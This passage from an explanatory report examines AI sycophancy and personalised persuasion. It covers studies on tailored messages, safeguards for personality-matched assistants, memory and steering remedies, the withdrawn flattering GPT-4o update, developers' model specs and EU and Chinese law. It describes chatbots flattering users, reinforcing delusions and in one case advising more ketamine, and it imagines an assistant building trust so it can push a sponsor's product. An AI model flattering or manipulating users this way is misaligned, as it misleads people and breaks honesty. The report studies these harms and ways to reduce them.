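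No ethical researcher would try to induce a delusion in an experiment, so transcripts are the only direct record of how one develops in conversation. A transcript can show whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea, whether the chatbot ever objected, and what it advised. Advice to take more ketamine is bad whether or not the chatbot caused the user's illness.

### Persuasion toward someone else's aim

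The flattering chatbot in the simulations strengthens whichever belief the user voices, without favoring any particular conclusion. An advertiser or a political campaign, however, wants people to reach a specific conclusion and might use their traits to lead them to it. To sell the same phone, an advertiser could promise an extravert a livelier social life and an anxious person a reliable way to call for help.

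Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages for particular personality traits, political ideologies or moral values. Across four studies with 1,788 people, messages that fitted the reader had more influence than messages that weren't personalised. The topics ranged from consumer products to climate policy, and a short prompt naming the trait was enough to tailor a message. Of the persuasion research discussed here, this work comes closest to personality matching, although it matches a message to the reader instead of giving the assistant a matching character.

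In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) paired 900 people with either a human or GPT-4 for a live debate, and gave some of the opponents basic information about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. The odds that a participant would move toward the opponent's side were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. When these two opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage over humans was not statistically significant. This suggests that the information helped, but a significant result beside a non-significant one doesn't prove that the two differ. The information was also demographic, so the experiment doesn't test personality.

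Larger studies have found personalisation less important. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive and better prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive, both larger effects than that of personalisation. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make those claims less accurate. In *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, Petrova (2026) describes other research in which neither customised messages nor long conversations were more persuasive than a single basic argument.

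Fit might still matter because a poor match can backfire. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people decide how to change US defence spending after talking to a neutral chatbot or to one of two that framed the question around particular values. The framing shifted people's choices without false claims or open partisanship. But when the frame clashed with their own values, some participants held to their original preference more firmly. Knowing someone's values may therefore help a persuader more by showing which frames to avoid than by showing which one is best.

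#### Why the findings differ

The studies compare personalised messages with different baselines. Making a weak generic message relevant to the reader can help a lot, but there is less room to improve one that is already dense and well argued. A short advertisement contains few facts and depends heavily on its appeal, whereas a conversation about tax policy can rely on information that would interest most readers, whatever their personality.

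Sample size matters as well. Suppose attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual threshold, researchers need about

$$n = 16\left(\frac{25}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people in each group. With 200 per group, they can reliably detect a difference of about 7 points, and to detect half a point they need 40,000. If the true benefit of personalisation is small, a small study will usually miss it, and the ones that do report a significant effect will tend to overstate it. Designs in which each person rates several messages need fewer participants, but a message that people rate as persuasive hasn't necessarily changed their minds.

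The quality of the personal information also limits what tailoring can achieve. Laboratory studies can take traits from a questionnaire, while a company would often have to infer them. With inferences as accurate as GPT-4's from Facebook posts, about 60% of messages would match their readers. Suppose a matched message gains $b$ over a generic one and a mismatched message loses the same amount. The average gain is then

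$$0.6b - 0.4b = 0.2b$$

so four-fifths of the laboratory benefit disappears. A campaign that sends millions of messages at almost no cost might still find the remainder worth having.

These experiments measure the effect of a tailored message or a short debate from a stranger. None tests the persuasion that a personal assistant makes most feasible. An assistant could earn a user's trust through months of agreeable and useful answers, and then recommend a sponsor's product in the same voice. It wouldn't need to tailor the recommendation itself, because the user would already be inclined to accept it. In the worked example, the assistant's word raises an employee's confidence from 60% to 86% if the employee believes the assistant is right 80% of the time, and to 93% if the employee believes it is right 90% of the time. Agreement did raise trust in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, by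 6% to 9% in the live chat and one of the experiments with imagined conflicts.

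## Safeguards and limits on matching

A simple safeguard is to let a user profile change an assistant's tone but not its facts or judgements. Suppose the new company has lost money for two years and has enough cash for about eight months, and the anxious employee and a bold, impatient colleague both ask whether it is financially sound.

| Part of the answer | For the anxious employee | For the bold colleague |
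|---|---|---|
| Opening | It makes sense to check this before you give up a secure job. | (none) |
| Verdict | I wouldn't call the company financially sound. | No, it isn't sound. |
| Facts | It lost money in each of the last two years, and its cash will last about eight months. | Two years of losses, about eight months of cash. |
| Next step | You could ask what new funding it expects. One short email is enough. | Ask what new funding it expects. |

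The two answers differ in warmth and length but give the same facts, verdict and next step. To check that readers take the same message from both, a developer could show each version to people who know nothing about either user and ask how likely the company is to survive the year. If readers of the gentle version say 70% and readers of the blunt one say 50%, the tone has changed the message readers take from the answer.

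Jain and colleagues suggest an automatic check that would compare an answer written with the user's context to one written without it, and offer other perspectives if the first agreed too much with the user. They haven't tested this. The check would require at least two answers to every question, and some of the differences it found would be useful, such as advice that takes the user's savings into account.

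Evidence is mixed on whether developers can change a model's tone without other effects. A friendly tone didn't affect people's judgements in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report that training models to be warm makes them less reliable. A developer who trains only for warmth would therefore still have to check that the model's answers are accurate.

### When emphasis is part of the substance

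The rule is harder to apply when the employee asks whether to take the job, because good advice depends partly on the person. Let $p$ be the chance that the company fails, $G$ what the person gains if it survives, and $L$ what they lose if it fails. The expected benefit of moving is

$$(1-p)G - pL$$

Suppose a decision has a probability $p = 0.3$ of causing a loss $L$ and otherwise brings a gain $G = 10$. The expected benefit, $(1 - p)G - pL$, is 2.5 for a colleague who would lose 15 and −2 for an employee who would lose 30. A profile may therefore change the advice through $G$ and $L$, but it should not change the forecast $p$.

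But assistants rarely state $p$. Readers estimate it from the facts in the answer, and a short answer has room for only a few. The assistant might tell the employee about the shrinking cash and a lawsuit, and tell the colleague about a large new customer and rising sales. All four facts could be true and the tone identical, yet the employee would expect failure and the colleague would expect success. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not detect this selective use of facts.

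One solution is for both answers to include every fact that would substantially change the forecast. This makes the answers longer, which is worse for the impatient colleague. It also doesn't settle how large $L$ should be. An employee who wants to overcome their anxiety may not want an assistant to treat their dread as a measure of what they would lose.

### Weakening the match, adding viewpoints and choosing traits

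Zhu and colleagues worry that matched models could trap people in echo chambers, especially people high in neuroticism or low in openness. They propose several safeguards but leave testing them to future work.

Their first proposal is to monitor conversations and automatically weaken the match when it seems to reinforce extreme or harmful behaviour. With PAS, the system could reduce $\alpha$, the size of the shift in the model's activations. Detecting harm reliably is difficult. Suppose 1% of conversations are harmful in this way, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags 90 harmful ones and 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of its interventions are mistakes. Even a correct intervention changes the assistant's manner just when a distressed user may be relying on it most. Weakening the assistant's personality also does not remove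 the user's opinions from its memory.

They also suggest adding other viewpoints, with a score that balances fit against diversity. The simplest version would be

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{fit} + \lambda\,\text{diversity}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much diversity counts. An answer with a fit of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.2 loses to one with a fit of 0.6 and a diversity of 0.7 once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.375. Neither term measures accuracy, though. If the accounts show eight months of cash, an alternative view on that point is simply wrong.

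The closest evidence comes from experiments without personality matching. In Hruschka and Appel's study, chatbots that opposed people's political views made those views less polarised, but contradicting people's guesses in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle did not clearly help them. Contradicting people may therefore work better on political questions, where they already know the alternatives.

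Zhu and colleagues want users to control which traits a system may use. They also call for encryption and for storing personality profiles separately from identities. The employee could let the assistant use their conscientiousness but not their neuroticism, though the model may still notice the worry in their messages. Jain and colleagues suggest more visible controls, such as pinning the memory profile to the top of the chat and marking which details affected each answer. A user could then spot a wrong or outdated note when it affects an answer, but the screen would be more cluttered.

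### Bounds and who sets them

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) propose limits on personalisation at three levels. The first is law, so nobody may personalise a model to incite genocide, for example. Within the law, each company or developer community sets its own rules. One might allow models with far-right or far-left values, while another permits only centrist positions. Users can then choose anything the law and those rules allow, and a rule at a lower level can't override one above it.

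Much of the protection comes from the middle level, the provider's rules. For example, if a manager wants to trick a colleague into taking over a failing project, the misleading message may well be legal, so only those rules would stop an assistant from writing it.

Somebody has to set these rules. Kirk and colleagues themselves criticise ordinary alignment because its feedback typically comes from fewer than 100 people, who follow guidelines written by a few developers. Personalisation is supposed to give users more say, but if companies set the bounds, developers still make the most contested decisions. Users can switch to a provider with different rules, but they may lose years of stored memory. Companies might also loosen their rules to attract users, since Kirk and colleagues list profit among the motives that shape them.

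Who should set the limits on personalisation is an open question, and different philosophies would approach it differently. John Stuart Mill's harm principle would let people personalise a model as they like if they harm nobody else. Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas would put more weight on whether individual choices serve the community. An assistant that always takes its user's side politically might satisfy Mill's principle when one person uses it, but millions of such assistants could divide a society.

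Kirk and colleagues list memory, along with style and reading level, among the things users could control freely because the risk to others is low. Later experiments also cast doubt on including memory in that list. Memory notes have changed models' answers to moral dilemmas, and memory profiles have made some models more likely to clear users of blame in conflicts with other people. These results give providers a reason to limit how an assistant uses memory, even if users decide what it contains.

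User control also takes effort. Kirk and colleagues point out that people from minority groups may have to do more of this work, because the default settings suit them less well.

### Remedies and the numbers behind them

Many of the useful figures on remedies come from experiments designed to measure the problem. They show how much a developer might gain by changing a system, but not how well a finished safeguard would work.

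#### Instructions

One line in a prompt can tell a model not to simply agree, but disagreeing doesn't necessarily make it accurate. In the number puzzle, only about half as many people found the rule with a chatbot that contradicted them as with one that ignored their guess. This suggests that prompts should tell a model to assess the question as if it didn't know the user's view, rather than to push back.

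Developers may also be able to reduce sycophancy by removing the instruction to use the person's traits. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, memory profiles raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy by 33 percentage points more than raw conversations did, and that instruction may explain part of the gap.

#### Filtering the profile

In the PRISK experiments by Wang and colleagues, adding a profile lowered models' resistance to sycophancy by an average of 56 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the profile altogether would reverse that drop, but it would also remove all the benefits of personalisation.

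Removing only irrelevant details would prevent intrusive personal references but would probably do less to reduce sycophancy, because the user's opinion on a question is highly relevant to it. A better filter would distinguish circumstances from opinions. For a question about the new company's finances, it would give the model the amount the employee has saved but withhold their belief that the company is failing. This would suit an assistant meant to serve the user, but not one meant to imitate them, since imitation depends on knowing their opinions.

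#### Changing what memory keeps

Bensal and colleagues' results suggest that storing more of the original conversation would help substantially. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 adopted the user's wrong answer about seven times as often when given Mem0's notes as when given the whole chat. But including months of chats in every prompt would be expensive and would expose more private information with each request.

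An easier option is for memory notes to include the source of a user's belief and any objection to it. "The user thinks the company is failing" could become "The user thinks the company is failing, based on a colleague's rumour; the assistant found no evidence for it." Deleting such beliefs entirely would also remove useful corrections, because memory notes helped the models correct their answers in most moral dilemmas where the simulated user had been right.

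#### Steering against sycophancy

A developer can subtract a sycophancy vector from a model's activations while the model generates text. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found in *Persona Vectors* that this reduced sycophancy, but that strong steering also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. Using the vector during training lowered those scores less. In the *SYNC* experiments, the new steering method never outperformed the alternatives on sycophancy.

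Steering can also make a model less likely to agree with users when they are right. Suppose an assistant agrees with 90% of users' true claims and 60% of their false ones, and steering lowers both figures by 20 percentage points. If the employee is 60% sure that the company is in trouble, the assistant's response should change their confidence as follows.

| Assistant | Employee's confidence if it agrees | Employee's confidence if it objects |
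|---|---|---|
| Before steering (90% and 60%) | 69% | 27% |
| After steering (70% and 40%) | 72% | 43% |

The steered assistant's agreement becomes slightly more informative, but its objections become much less so, because it now objects to many true claims. The steering would still look like a clear success in an evaluation that counts only how often the model agrees. Evaluators therefore need to test steering on users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

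### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. In an explanation quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. The frank answer wins on the main signal alone. If the developer adds the two scores together, the flattering answer wins by 1.4 to 1.3, although the main signal hasn't changed.

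OpenAI also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. ChatGPT's standing instructions at the time to match the user's tone and "vibe" may also have contributed. OpenAI replaced them with instructions to be warm but honest and to avoid unfounded flattery.

The company's pre-release tests had not caught the problem. Users in early trials seemed to like the new model, a few expert testers felt that something was off, and no launch test specifically measured sycophancy. User approval is a poor safeguard against sycophancy because flattery is partly a way of winning approval.

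#### Later measurements

OpenAI later scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores in training GPT-5. According to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, the company reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. The test used prompts chosen to provoke sycophancy, so these figures aren't rates for ordinary conversations. OpenAI also reported that, in early measurements of real ChatGPT traffic, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

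A model can do well on such tests and still be vulnerable to sycophancy when it has a user's profile. In the PRISK experiments, the later GPT-5.4 resisted sycophancy fairly well without personal context but poorly with a profile. To find out whether personalisation is safe, developers need to run their sycophancy tests with realistic profiles and memories.

Anthropic examined a million conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026 and found sycophancy most often in conversations about relationships. For example, Claude would agree that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Hindustan Times reports that after Anthropic used these findings in training, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. The article doesn't give the underlying rates, so it is unclear how much sycophancy remained. Cheng, who led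 the experiments on people's conduct in conflicts, points out that a model can't tell which parts of a user's account are wrong. An assistant can at least say that it has heard only one side.

### Developers' written rules

The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how its models should behave, ranked its rules by authority. A model could set aside the lowest kind, called guidelines, because of hints in a conversation or the user's history. For example, a history of short questions could justify shorter answers. The model could set aside user-level defaults only on explicit request. OpenAI also committed to never letting personalisation in ChatGPT override anything above a guideline.

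OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section on how memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules because it thinks style should follow each user's preferences. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can explicitly ask for an answer from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

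This is close to the rule that a model may adapt its tone but not the substance of its answers, unless the user explicitly asks. The exception respects users' choices, but a request can stay in effect after the reason for it has passed. Someone who writes "answer from a libertarian perspective" in their custom instructions while preparing for a debate may still be getting libertarian answers months later, after forgetting why they asked for them.

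One of OpenAI's examples resembles the employee's question. A model that helps someone compare job offers may use priorities they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them. This safeguard is sensible and adds only a sentence for the user to read. But the case is easy because the person stated the priority. It would be harder to decide whether a model may infer from the employee's anxious tone that they value security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly thinks many of the new examples have answers that are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

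Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of the guidelines. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short prompts covering the whole of an earlier version to test whether models complied with it. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

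These scores cover much more than sycophancy, and the prompts were simple, everyday requests. The two-point difference between the newer models could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also graded the answers, so it may have favoured responses like its own. The scores are better evidence of a general improvement since GPT-4o than of how any model treats a user whose opinions it knows. However, OpenAI notes that older models were at a disadvantage because the rules had changed since their training.

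Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026. It wants Claude to adapt its tone and style to the setting while keeping the same underlying values and character. It also tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. The employee might want reassurance every evening but, on reflection, prefer to learn to make decisions without it. Claude has to judge what the employee would endorse, and it could be wrong.

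### Law

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. An assistant that used an employee's money troubles to push them into a ruinous loan might break these rules. One that merely agrees too often probably wouldn't, because it would be hard to show both manipulation and significant harm. The Act's list of vulnerabilities doesn't include personality traits such as neuroticism.

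The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as a company builds a profile of a user. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests, preferences or behaviour. Inferring someone's traits from their chats fits that definition. People can ask to see and correct their data, and in some circumstances can object to its use. These rights are easier to exercise when the profile consists of written notes than when it is a learned vector that nobody can read.

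GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit, but choosing a gentler tone is unlikely to count as one. Its stricter rules on health data and political opinions may matter more. A note that the employee has panic attacks could be health data, and an assistant that mirrors a user's politics must first infer them. Kirk and colleagues warn that the amount of personal information involved could make it hard for providers to comply.

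China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 covered products that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, so it was aimed more at companions than at work assistants. The draft barred providers from manipulating users emotionally or designing a service to make them dependent, and required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Such rules deal mainly with attachment, so an assistant could comply with them and still adopt its user's opinions.
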